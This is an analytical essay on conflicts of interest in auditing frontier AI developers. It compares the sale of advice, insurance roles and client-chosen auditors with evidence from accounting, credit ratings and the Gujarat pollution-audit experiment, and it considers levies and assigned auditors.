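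*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and more than 40 co-authors, makes the most detailed proposal for separation. It sets out how outsiders should audit the developers of the most capable AI models, and recommends restricting non-audit services and setting "strict boundaries" between assurance and other work, such as consulting. It also recommends that auditors disclose financial and advisory ties, and wait before moving to or from the companies they audit. Two of the co-authors work for AIUC, whose certification process would be hard to reconcile with such boundaries, although the paper notes that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

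The history of accounting gives one reason to set such boundaries early: advisory income gave the large firms both a motive to resist reform and the means to do so. In June 2000, the SEC proposed to ban auditors from selling certain services to audit clients. Moore and colleagues, in their paper on moral seduction, recount how the large accounting firms lobbied against the plan and sharply increased their political donations. Under pressure from members of Congress, the SEC compromised and let firms keep consulting as long as their clients disclosed the fees.

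However, restricting advice could make AI auditors more dependent on the few developers they audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one client, and note that other industries often cap each client's share of a firm's annual fees at 10% or 15%. An auditor whose only income was equal fees from frontier developers would need at least seven of them to stay below 15%, and there may not be enough developers for every auditor to do this. The paper suggests that AI might need a higher limit. It also points out that an auditor could stay under the limit more easily if it had other clients or sold services besides auditing.

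## The case for combining the roles

The argument for letting one organisation set standards, advise and audit is that what it learns in one role helps it in the others. A firm that helped build a company's safeguards already knows where they are weak, whereas an outside auditor has to find the weaknesses and may fail to. Banning the combination removes a source of bias, but it may also mean that auditors know less about the safeguards they check.

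### What an auditor learns by advising

A knowledge spillover occurs when something an auditor learns while advising a client makes that client's audit better or cheaper. In *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence* (1984), the accounting researcher Dan Simunic modelled a firm that sells audits and advice to the same client. For example, if the auditors can use the consultants' work on how a retailer tracks its stock, they need fewer hours to become equally sure that the stock figures are right, so the same assurance costs less.

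The client's total audit bill could still rise or fall. If assurance becomes 20% cheaper and the client buys the same amount, the bill falls by 20%. If the lower price leads the client to buy 30% more, the bill rises by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Simunic found that companies that bought consulting from their auditors paid higher audit fees. This could be because of a spillover, or simply because complicated companies need more of both services.

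In *The Provision of Non-Audit Services by Auditors* (1999), the economist Benito Arruñada argued that selling audits and other services together lowers total costs, makes auditors more competent and increases competition between firms. A firm with many sources of income also depends less on any one client. Arruñada wanted regulators to make firms disclose how diversified their income was, and otherwise to let firms and clients discover which mix of services worked best.

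AIUC's founders describe something like a spillover in AI. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Rune Kvist said that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in AIUC's first round of tests on a client's agent. AIUC then helps the client add safeguards, such as a filter that catches unsupported answers, and those failure rates often drop by 90% in later rounds, which would reduce a 25% rate to 2.5%.

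But AIUC measured that improvement with its own tests, and real attackers adapt. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host and an investor in AIUC, cited *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study in which human attackers eventually got past essentially every defence they faced. An adviser who knows what the tests contain may fix the weaknesses they cover and leave others open. Kvist replied that AIUC runs several rounds of testing and adds new attacks every quarter, and admitted that deciding when to stop testing is a judgement call.

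In Simunic's model, the auditor keeps some of the saving from a spillover as profit unless competition forces it to pass on the whole amount. The spillover makes the auditor more likely to find a problem, but the extra profit gives it more to lose by reporting one. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

### What the Panel on Audit Effectiveness found

In its *Report and Recommendations* (2000), the Panel on Audit Effectiveness made an early attempt to look for spillovers in real audits. The Public Oversight Board, which monitored the American accounting profession's self-regulation, had appointed the eight-member Panel in 1998 at the request of the SEC's chairman.

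The Panel's reviewers examined a set of audits by the largest firms. In 37 of them, or 29%, the auditor had also sold the client services other than audit and tax work. The reviewers filled in an extra questionnaire about each of these audits and sometimes interviewed the staff who had done the other work. They concluded that the other work had made the audit more effective in about a quarter of the 37 cases. In the rest they saw no effect or were neutral, and they found no case of harm.

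In 15 of the 37 cases, there was a clear risk of self-review because the auditors' other work involved figures in the client's accounts or the systems that produced them. The reviewers judged that the auditors had examined those areas objectively and remained independent in all 15.

The 37 audits are real evidence for spillovers, but weak evidence that combining the roles is safe. Even if they were a random sample, finding no harm in any of them would be statistically consistent with harm in up to about 8% of such audits. For the 15 riskier ones, the figure is about 18%. The sample probably included few clients that, like Enron, paid their auditor more for consulting than for auditing. In 1999, only 4% of the five largest firms' SEC-registered audit clients did so.

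The reviewers also had to rely on questionnaires, interviews and audit files to detect lost independence. An auditor who has unconsciously favoured a client is unlikely to leave a record of it, and the Panel quoted an earlier warning that a "smoking gun" would probably not turn up even if consulting did compromise auditors. The Panel also had ties to the profession. The eight large firms whose audits it examined, including Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, paid for the study, and retired partners from such firms made up its staff.

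The Panel could not agree on whether to ban most non-audit services to audit clients. Members who opposed a ban saw no reason to prohibit services that nobody had linked to an audit failure. Some Panel members later argued, in an article for the Cato Institute, that the SEC had failed to separate auditing from consulting mainly because it lacked evidence of such a link. Panel member Zoe-Vonna Palmrose later studied the question with William Kinney and Susan Scholz, and they found fewer corrections to published accounts among companies that bought tax services from their auditors.

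### Too few experts

An independent auditor is of little use if it can't find the problems. Suppose a firm that advises an AI developer finds 80% of the serious problems in its models and reports 70% of those it finds. Outsiders learn of 56% of the problems. An independent but less expert firm might find 40% and report 95% of those, so outsiders would learn of only 38%. The adviser would have to suppress more than half of what it found before outsiders learned more from the less expert firm.

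The numbers are invented, but the shortage is a real concern. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI to have deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance, but acknowledge that one organisation may not have it all. They also want the number of audit providers to grow quickly without a loss of quality, which will be hard if every organisation wants the same few specialists.

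A ban on advice could make recruitment even harder. Accounting firms told the Panel on Audit Effectiveness that their technology specialists, actuaries and valuation experts had little interest in auditing for its own sake and kept their skills up to date through consulting. The panel members who opposed a ban feared that these specialists would avoid clients for whom they could only do audit work. Engineers who enjoy building safeguards for AI agents might likewise have little interest in a job that consists entirely of checking other people's safeguards.

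Clients may be short of expertise too. AIUC's smallest customer had two or three employees when it began working with AIUC, which had to help it put the required safeguards in place. Panel members who opposed a ban worried that companies with the weakest controls might not fix them if they had to find and pay a second firm.

A ban on selling advice to audit clients would still let a firm advise one developer and audit another, which would keep its specialists busy and their skills current. The Panel members who favoured a ban pointed out that 75% of the largest firms' SEC-registered audit clients already bought no consulting from their auditors, yet the firms' consulting businesses were growing quickly.

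The shortage becomes a serious objection when only one firm can do a particular job, such as testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The developer then has to choose between good advice and a good audit, whereas a second capable firm would let it use one for each. In such cases, the Panel members who supported a ban would have let a company buy other services from its auditor if its independent directors found that no other supplier could serve it equally well, sent that finding to the regulators and disclosed the fee to shareholders.

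Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could fill gaps in their knowledge by subcontracting or forming consortia. For instance, an independent lead auditor could hire the one firm able to run a biological test but write the conclusion itself. The specialist might still have a conflict of interest, but it would no longer decide alone whether the developer passed.

### Learning from the standard in use

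A standard setter that also tests products can see which of its requirements work. It may discover that companies with the required filter still leak data, or that companies must submit the same evidence for two requirements. A committee that publishes a standard and then waits several years to revise it may learn of such problems late, and AI agents change much faster than that.

AIUC's quarterly revisions draw on this kind of experience. Dattani says the companies AIUC certifies suggest safeguards that have worked for them, and that researchers and security vendors contribute findings. AIUC also keeps a database of real incidents and uses it to design tests. Mindgard reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many controls for voice agents, which were spreading rapidly.

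The same closeness gives clients a way to influence the criteria. A company that makes voice agents knows how they fail, but it also knows which requirements would be expensive for it and which would be difficult for a competitor. Kvist found most of the standard uncontroversial, partly because much of it calls for companies to disclose what they do instead of setting a limit. The harder decisions concerned harms to society, such as products helping people launch larger cyberattacks, because the individual companies that buy agents did not prioritize these harms. AIUC used its own judgement to include some of them, so the standard's treatment of these harms depends heavily on AIUC's willingness to resist its customers' preferences.

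A standard setter can also learn how its standard works in practice without selling anything to the companies that use it. AIUC's own report on AI insurance, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), offers the Closed Claims Project as a model. American anaesthetists in the project study insurers' files on settled malpractice claims to find out how patients came to harm, and their profession has used the lessons to improve its standards. They do not have to sell the insurers anything or certify any hospital to get this evidence. Auditors could similarly share anonymised results with an independent AI standard setter. The main obstacle is that companies have to agree to share information about their failures, and a certifier can make this a condition of the certificate.

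### Insurance as a reason to be strict

AIUC's most distinctive argument is that selling insurance corrects the conflict created by its other roles. When Labenz asked how AIUC would avoid the fate of the credit rating agencies, Kvist answered that insurance gives it "skin in the game". He said Moody's risked its reputation if its ratings proved wrong, but nothing made it pay for the losses.

The founders point to the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin helped set up in Philadelphia in 1752. Because the company had to pay when a house burned down, it set rules on how people should build and sent inspectors to check. Later, the insurers that paid for losses also funded Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products.

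AIUC's position is different. Dattani said in the interview that it would become a managing general agent, and that insurers would pay it according to the profit they made on the policies. If losses were large, AIUC would receive much less or nothing. He also said AIUC preferred to work with established insurers "rather than having our own balance sheet". TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of a later interview with Kvist, also describes traditional insurers as holding the risk.

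AIUC is an agent with a share of the profit. The table compares three ways of being paid when a group of certified companies pays a hypothetical $10 million in premiums. It leaves out expenses and, for the insurer, any commission.

| Claims in the year | Insurer holding all the risk | Agent on a 15% commission | Agent on 25% of any profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | Gains $6 million | Earns $1.5 million | Earns $1.5 million |
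| $24 million | Loses $14 million | Earns $1.5 million | Earns nothing |

The extra $20 million in claims costs the insurer the full $20 million, but it costs the agent with a profit share $1.5 million. The profit share is a better incentive than a flat commission, which pays the same however badly the agents behave. But once claims reach $10 million, there is no profit left to share, so further losses cost the agent nothing.

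AIUC also charges developers for certification, and Kvist agreed that prices range from five to six figures a year. Suppose a doubtful AI product would bring in a $100,000 certification fee and a $200,000 insurance premium, but would probably cause $500,000 in claims. An insurer that also certified products would expect to lose $200,000 and should refuse to certify it. If the other policies were profitable, an insurance agent with a 25% profit share would lose $75,000 of that share but collect the $100,000 fee, so it would gain $25,000 by certifying the product. These figures are illustrative, and the founders did not disclose AIUC's actual share.

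Kvist reasonably replies that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, and it would go out of business. The same threat to future income restrains large auditors, but here it has the advantage that insurers see the claims and have money at stake. This restraint depends on insurers watching AIUC closely, though, and they could watch a certifier that sold no insurance just as closely.

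Acting for both customers and insurers also creates conflicts of interest. *Commercial insurance intermediaries*, a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, found significant conflicts at some large intermediaries, particularly where one group held several roles and acted for both sides. AIUC similarly works for both the developers it certifies and the insurers that cover them.

### Losses that insurance misses

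Insurance can make a certifier careful only about losses that lead to claims, and liability insurance pays nothing for harm that nobody can trace to the insured company. AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million, and any damage beyond that falls on the developer, the victims or the public. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the worst harms, such as chemical or biological attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI, need specially designed arrangements, possibly including government support. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic losses too large for private insurers.

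Some insurers are withdrawing from smaller AI risks too. Since 1 January 2026, standard clauses have allowed them to exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies, according to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, an industry newsletter. AIUC estimates in its report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from conventional policies that neither include nor exclude it. AIUC sells products to companies worried about such gaps, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

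Many certified agents may also rely on the same underlying model. A flaw in that model could lead dozens of companies to file claims at once. Those claims could wipe out the year's profit, after which further claims would no longer reduce AIUC's pay.

Timing weakens the incentive further. AIUC's certificates last a year, but insurance claims can take much longer to settle. Dattani recalled that when computers created new kinds of loss in the 2000s, insurers and customers spent years in court over what their policies covered. If an agent gives bad medical advice this year and the lawsuit ends in four years, AIUC may have collected its profit share before the insurer pays the claim, unless its contract with the insurer delays that share or lets the insurer take it back. Dattani suggested that some policies could pay a fixed sum as soon as an agent demonstrably misbehaves. That would work when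 an agent invents a refund policy, which a transcript can prove within days, but not when nobody notices a fault until much later.

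## The case that who pays and chooses the auditor matters more

An auditor that sells no advice still depends on the company that hires it, pays it and can replace it. Schellman, for example, advertises that it only does assessments, but the companies it assesses choose it and pay its fees. People who hold the third position on AI assurance think this dependence causes most of the harm, and that a ban on selling advice would therefore leave the main problem in place.

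### The client's hold over its auditor

A ban on advice removes N, the profit from advice, from the inequality in the case for separation, q(A + N) > dL, but leaves A, the future profit from auditing. With no advice to sell, the auditor in the earlier example did better by reporting a problem when the chance of exposure was 10%. If that chance is only 4%, the expected cost of silence falls to $0.8 million while the expected cost of reporting stays at $1 million, so the auditor does better by staying silent.

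If the client cannot dismiss the auditor, q falls to zero and the auditor loses nothing by reporting the problem, however small the chance of exposure.

The inequality describes an auditor that already has the job, but a company can also avoid a critical report by choosing a lenient auditor at the start. Suppose three firms offer to audit an AI developer, and two of them are known to be strict. The developer can hire the third without threatening or bribing anyone. If other developers do the same, the strict firms have to relax their standards or lose business.

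### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its High Court introduced private environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections were not controlling pollution. Each plant with high pollution potential hires an auditor. The auditor's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

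Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, despite strict formal rules (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported.

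The experiment covered all 473 plants that appeared to need these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a treatment group for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued to hire and pay their own auditors. The treatment had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
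3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of control plants, so the researchers could compare reported and measured pollution under both systems.

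At the control plants, the auditors' reports were badly wrong. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while re-checks found 59% above it. Auditors also reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. The re-checks did not show this pattern, as they would have if plants had produced it by cleaning up only as much as the law required.

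| Result | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit in audits compared with re-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The treatment thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors still shaded their figures, as the particle readings show.

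Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked for treatment and control plants at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treatment plant than at a control plant. This makes it unlikely that the treatment simply attracted more honest firms. When Duflo and colleagues repeated this within-firm comparison using the gap between audits and re-checks, the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

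About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference, and reducing the influence of the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts and many stayed above the limits. Accurate reports put these plants at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Better audits therefore reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them.

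### What the package leaves open

All the treatment plants got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, and the sample was too small to test each part separately, so the experiment cannot show how much any one of them achieved. The re-checks and accuracy bonuses might have produced most of the improvement even if plants had kept choosing their own auditors. It is also possible that random assignment would have done little without the re-checks.

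Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could secretly add to a higher fee in return for a good report. With re-checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency because plants would still hire them. An auditor that nobody could dismiss might still skip the sampling if the fee did not cover it.

When the accuracy bonuses began, reported pollution at treatment plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants. That suggests the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but the researchers introduced them at every treatment plant at once, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

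The experiment also did not vary whether auditors sold advice, so it does not show that having clients choose and pay auditors does more harm than having auditors sell advice. It does show that a market in which clients choose and pay can produce very bad audits, and that a package of reforms can greatly improve them. It did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. It lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

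### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

Credit ratings provide evidence about the effect of payment alone. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its bonds, which are loans that investors can buy and sell. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds but took payment from different parties.

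*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds before S&P switched, then rose until the two no longer differed. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change.

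The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fees were influencing its judgement.

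Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default after issuers began to pay. The paper's explanation is that companies share private information with a rater they have a contract with, so some of the more favourable ratings were deserved. A similar argument is made that auditors learn from working closely with clients. Better information could also explain part of the pattern in fees, if an agency worked harder on the bonds that earned it the most. The two findings are compatible because paying clients may give a rater both better information and a reason to be generous.

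Charging investors again would not necessarily remove the bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors want those yields but face rules that make poorly rated bonds costly to hold, so they too benefit from a generous rating. Similarly, a bank that wants to use a particular AI model but needs a certificate to satisfy its regulator could, like the model's developer, benefit from a lenient audit.

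### Factories that pay for their own audits

Large brands often hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 such audits that one auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for problems such as child labour, blocked fire exits and pay below the minimum wage. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or an intermediary such as its agent paid for others.

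The study compared audits of the same factory over time. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or intermediary paid, a drop from an average of 6.5 to 5.9. The gap is about as large as the one associated with four extra training courses for the audit team's most highly trained member.

The brand usually decided who would pay, so the payer was not assigned at random, although managers told Short and colleagues that the decision did not depend on a factory's record. The study was mainly about the auditors' experience, training and gender, and included the payer only as a control variable. Nobody re-checked the audits, so some of the difference could reflect better conditions rather than softer reporting.

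The effect is small compared with the one in Gujarat, possibly because the brands kept control. They nearly always decided which factories the auditors would visit, and they remained customers of the auditing company even when a factory paid. In Gujarat, a plant both paid its auditor and could replace it. The industries and measurements differ so much that the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that control over hiring matters more than who pays the fee.

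### How developers can influence their assessors

AI developers have considerable control over the organisations that examine their models. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, says its members engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results. This lets the developer decide when an outsider looks and how closely, though it may be good engineering practice. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

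Developers can also use access to future models as leverage, even over nonprofits that take no fees. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually submit to evaluation voluntarily and negotiate the terms. Paying evaluators from a public fund would not remove this leverage unless the law also required developers to give them access.

### How a levy and assigned auditors would work

Under a levy, every developer above some size pays into a common fund. A public body or independent pool uses the money to hire auditors. It decides which auditors are competent, assigns one to each developer and receives the auditor's report. The developer has to cooperate but cannot choose, directly pay or dismiss the auditor.

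In a hypothetical scheme with five developers and three approved auditors, X, Y and Z, the fund needs $30 million a year: $25 million for five audits at $5 million each, $3 million to re-check samples of the auditors' work, and $2 million for administration. Each developer contributes in proportion to its revenue. X and Y can each handle two audits at a time, and Z can handle one. X recently advised one of the developers, Alder, so it cannot audit Alder. The body draws lots to choose among the assignments that meet these limits, and repeats the draw after two years.

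| Developer | Share of revenue | Annual levy | Auditor, years 1–2 | Auditor, years 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40% | $12 million | Y | Z |
| Birch | 25% | $7.5 million | X | Y |
| Cedar | 20% | $6 million | Z | X |
| Damson | 10% | $3 million | X | Y |
| Elm | 5% | $1.5 million | Y | X |

Suppose Y finds in the first year that Alder's safeguards against cyberattacks do not work. Alder might want a more forgiving auditor, but Y stays for the second year and earns the same $5 million whatever it reports. Alder owes its $12 million either way. Elm's audit costs more than three times its levy, so a small developer does not have to look for the cheapest auditor.

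The arrangement also reduces the need to cap each client's share of an auditor's income. X earns half its audit fees from examining Birch, but Birch cannot take that income away.

If Y also sold advice to Alder, Alder could still punish an unfavorable report by taking that work away. So even an assigned auditor needs at least a same-client ban, which would stop it from advising the developer it audits.

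### Current proposals

Few people have endorsed a detailed scheme of this kind for AI. Brundage and colleagues come closest to surveying the options. They list industry levies, pools run by regulators, payment by insurers, payment by businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work, and mixtures of these. They want others to explore these options urgently, and suggest that even a small levy could pay for many more audits. However, they don't recommend any of the options, because there is so little evidence about how well each works.

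The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to proposals for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would certify AI developers. Under the frameworks it discusses, including Connecticut's pilot scheme, developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers. The essay favours mandatory insurance instead. But developers who can choose their insurer may look for one with undemanding auditors.

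Other proposals would create a single body for the whole industry. Some are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that such proposals assume industry funding, which raises doubts about independence. It adds that it is still unclear how the body would be financed and whether developers could refuse it access.

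Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators who share an office and a social life with a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. The proposal deals mainly with access, and a developer could still choose the evaluators it embeds.

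*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, describes calls for private certifiers, a single testing body, government approval before release and embedded assessors. It warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the people their products affect.

### Objections to assigning auditors

Assignment moves power from the developer to the body that assigns auditors, so developers may try to influence that body. In the example, Alder supplies 40% of the budget. If the levy were voluntary, Alder could threaten to leave after a harsh audit, so the levy has to be compulsory. Even then, Alder could lobby over who runs the body and which auditors it approves, or hire its staff. A government that wants its own AI industry to win might also prefer reassuring reports. Such influence could weaken all five audits at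 once, whereas a developer that pressures its own auditor weakens only one. But outsiders can watch one public body more easily than five private contracts, particularly if it publishes its assignments and the results of its re-checks.

Random assignment could also send the wrong experts. In Gujarat, auditors measured the same pollutants with standard methods, so one certified firm could replace another. Examining an AI developer may require specialists in biology, cybersecurity and model training. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. If only Y employs biologists and the draw sends X to a developer whose models are unusually good at biology, X may miss the danger even though it is independent.

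The body could restrict each draw to auditors with the right skills, but with three auditors that may leave only one candidate. It could then let X lead the audit and assign Y's biologists to help. Longer assignments would also give auditors time to learn complicated systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest them when getting to know a client is expensive. The drawback is that auditors become familiar with the client. In the factory study, teams that included someone from an earlier audit of the same factory reported 4% fewer violations.

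A guaranteed fee may also make auditors lazy. If X receives $5 million whether it searches hard or runs routine tests, it has no financial reason to search hard. Critics of credit rating agencies have proposed assigning raters at random and paying them from a bond's proceeds. stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* replies that removing raters' reason to inflate ratings does not give them the incentive or the ability to rate accurately.

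The Gujarat experiment dealt with this through re-checks and accuracy pay, and a regulator that inspects auditors' work could add another incentive. But the engineering colleges that did the re-checks could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet. If an AI auditor finds a strange new way to make a model misbehave, a second team running standard tests may miss it, and a bonus for agreeing with the second team would penalise the better auditor. The body could instead pay for each confirmed discovery, though auditors might then concentrate on minor faults that are easy to find. It would have to weight the payments by the seriousness of each fault, which again depends on expert judgement.

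## Do auditors who sell advice audit worse

The Gujarat experiment was about hiring, paying and checking auditors. Research on American companies deals more directly with the sale of advice. In February 2001, the SEC began requiring public companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for the audit and for other services. If selling advice makes auditors lenient, companies that buy a lot of it from their auditors should have less reliable accounts than similar companies that buy little.

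One prominent study of the first fee disclosures found signs that auditors who also sold advice audited worse. Most later studies of the same period did not, although investors and lawyers acted as if the advisory fees mattered.

### How researchers measure audit quality

Outsiders cannot observe the chance that an auditor finds and reports a problem, so researchers use stand-ins.

One sign of an auditor's independence is a going-concern warning, in which the auditor reports that a company may not survive the coming year. The warning makes it hard for the company to raise money, so managers have good reason to press the auditor not to give one. The absence of a warning is harder to interpret because most companies don't deserve one, so researchers concentrate on companies already in financial trouble.

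Another measure of audit quality is the restatement, a correction to accounts that a company has already published with its auditor's approval. Restatements show only the errors that someone discovered. Larcker and Richardson (2003), in *Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices and Corporate Governance*, add that a restatement can happen because a good auditor forced the company to correct its figures.

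The most common stand-in for audit quality is discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments left to managers' judgement. Suppose a company reports a profit of $12 million but took in $7 million in cash from its business. The other $5 million are accruals, such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. Most accruals are routine. Researchers often estimate the routine part with the Jones model, which predicts a company's accruals from the change in its sales and the value of its plant and equipment. If the model predicts $3 million, the remaining $2 million counts as discretionary.

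Managers may have produced that $2 million by recording sales early or by being too optimistic about which customers would pay, or the company may have had an unusual year. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, a 2012 meta-analysis (a study that statistically combines earlier results), notes that managers can also use their discretion over accruals to give investors honest signals about future growth. It adds that researchers have no best model for separating discretionary accruals from the rest.

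These measures are popular partly because researchers can compute them from databases. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, found little evidence in earlier work that such measures capture what they are meant to. It therefore compared them with the failings that regulators and investors alleged in particular audits.

### The study that found a link

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* describes a study by Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson, who used the first disclosures to examine 3,074 companies outside the financial sector. The SEC had relied on data suggesting that only a little over a quarter of audit clients bought non-audit services. In the new filings, more than 95% did, and these services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor. The difference may be partly due to definitions,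 since non-audit fees include tax work as well as consulting.

The three researchers looked at whether companies met stock analysts' profit forecasts. A company that has earned 49 cents a share when analysts expect 50 has a strong reason to report another cent, and a lenient auditor might allow it. Companies that paid high non-audit fees were less likely to fall just short of the forecast and more likely to match it or beat it by a cent. Moving a typical company from the quarter of companies with the lowest non-audit share of fees to the quarter with the highest raised its chance of matching or just beating the forecast by 8%.

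Companies that bought more non-audit services also had larger discretionary accruals. In a third test, however, the researchers found no link between the fees and small increases in profit over the previous year. Nelson attributed this to investors at the time caring mostly about forecasts, which gave managers less reason to manufacture a small increase. That is plausible, but only two of the three tests support the claim.

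Managers can shift profits between years while staying within the accounting rules, for instance by taking a large charge now and reversing part of it later, so none of this was evidence of fraud. Nelson accepted that auditors might learn something useful from their other work, but the study suggested that, on average, any such benefit was smaller than the harm from auditors' greater willingness to go along with their clients.

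According to *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, the study appeared in 2002 and the drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act relied on it. The study therefore attracted a lot of scrutiny.

### What a share of fees leaves out

Much of that scrutiny concerned how Frankel, Johnson and Nelson measured an auditor's financial interest in its client. Their main measure was the non-audit share, which is non-audit fees divided by all the fees that the client pays its auditor. For Enron in 2000, in millions of dollars, it was

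**27 / (25 + 27) = 27/52 ≈ 52%**

The average company in the sample had a share of about half, so Enron looks ordinary on this measure.

The share doesn't show how much money is at stake. The table uses Enron's real fees. The other two clients are invented, as is the $200 million in yearly revenue of the local office that audits all three.

| Client | Audit fee | Non-audit fees | Non-audit share | Client's part of the office's revenue |
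|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | $25 million | $27 million | 52% | 26% |
| A small company | $25,000 | $27,000 | 52% | 0.03% |
| A large company that buys little advice | $25 million | $5 million | 17% | 15% |

Losing the small company would barely affect the office, but losing the large company that buys little advice would hurt it badly. Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew, who challenged the 2002 study a year later, found real examples of the same problem. Two companies in their sample each had a share of 73%, but one paid its auditor $71,000 in total and the other paid $5.7 million.

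Consulting can also make up a high share of fees because the audit was cheap. If Andersen had done more work on Enron's audit and charged $35 million for it, the share would have fallen to 44% without any change in the consulting. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies paying higher audit fees showed fewer signs of managed earnings, so some of the apparent harm from advice could come from less thorough audits.

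Ghosh (2009) writes that, according to economic theory, an auditor's temptation depends on client importance, meaning the client's fees as a proportion of the audit firm's revenue, and not on the non-audit share. That follows from DeAngelo's reasoning about what an auditor stands to lose. But the share is not meaningless. Dividing both sides of the earlier inequality, q(A + N) > dL, by the future audit profit A gives

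**q(1 + N/A) > d(L/A)**

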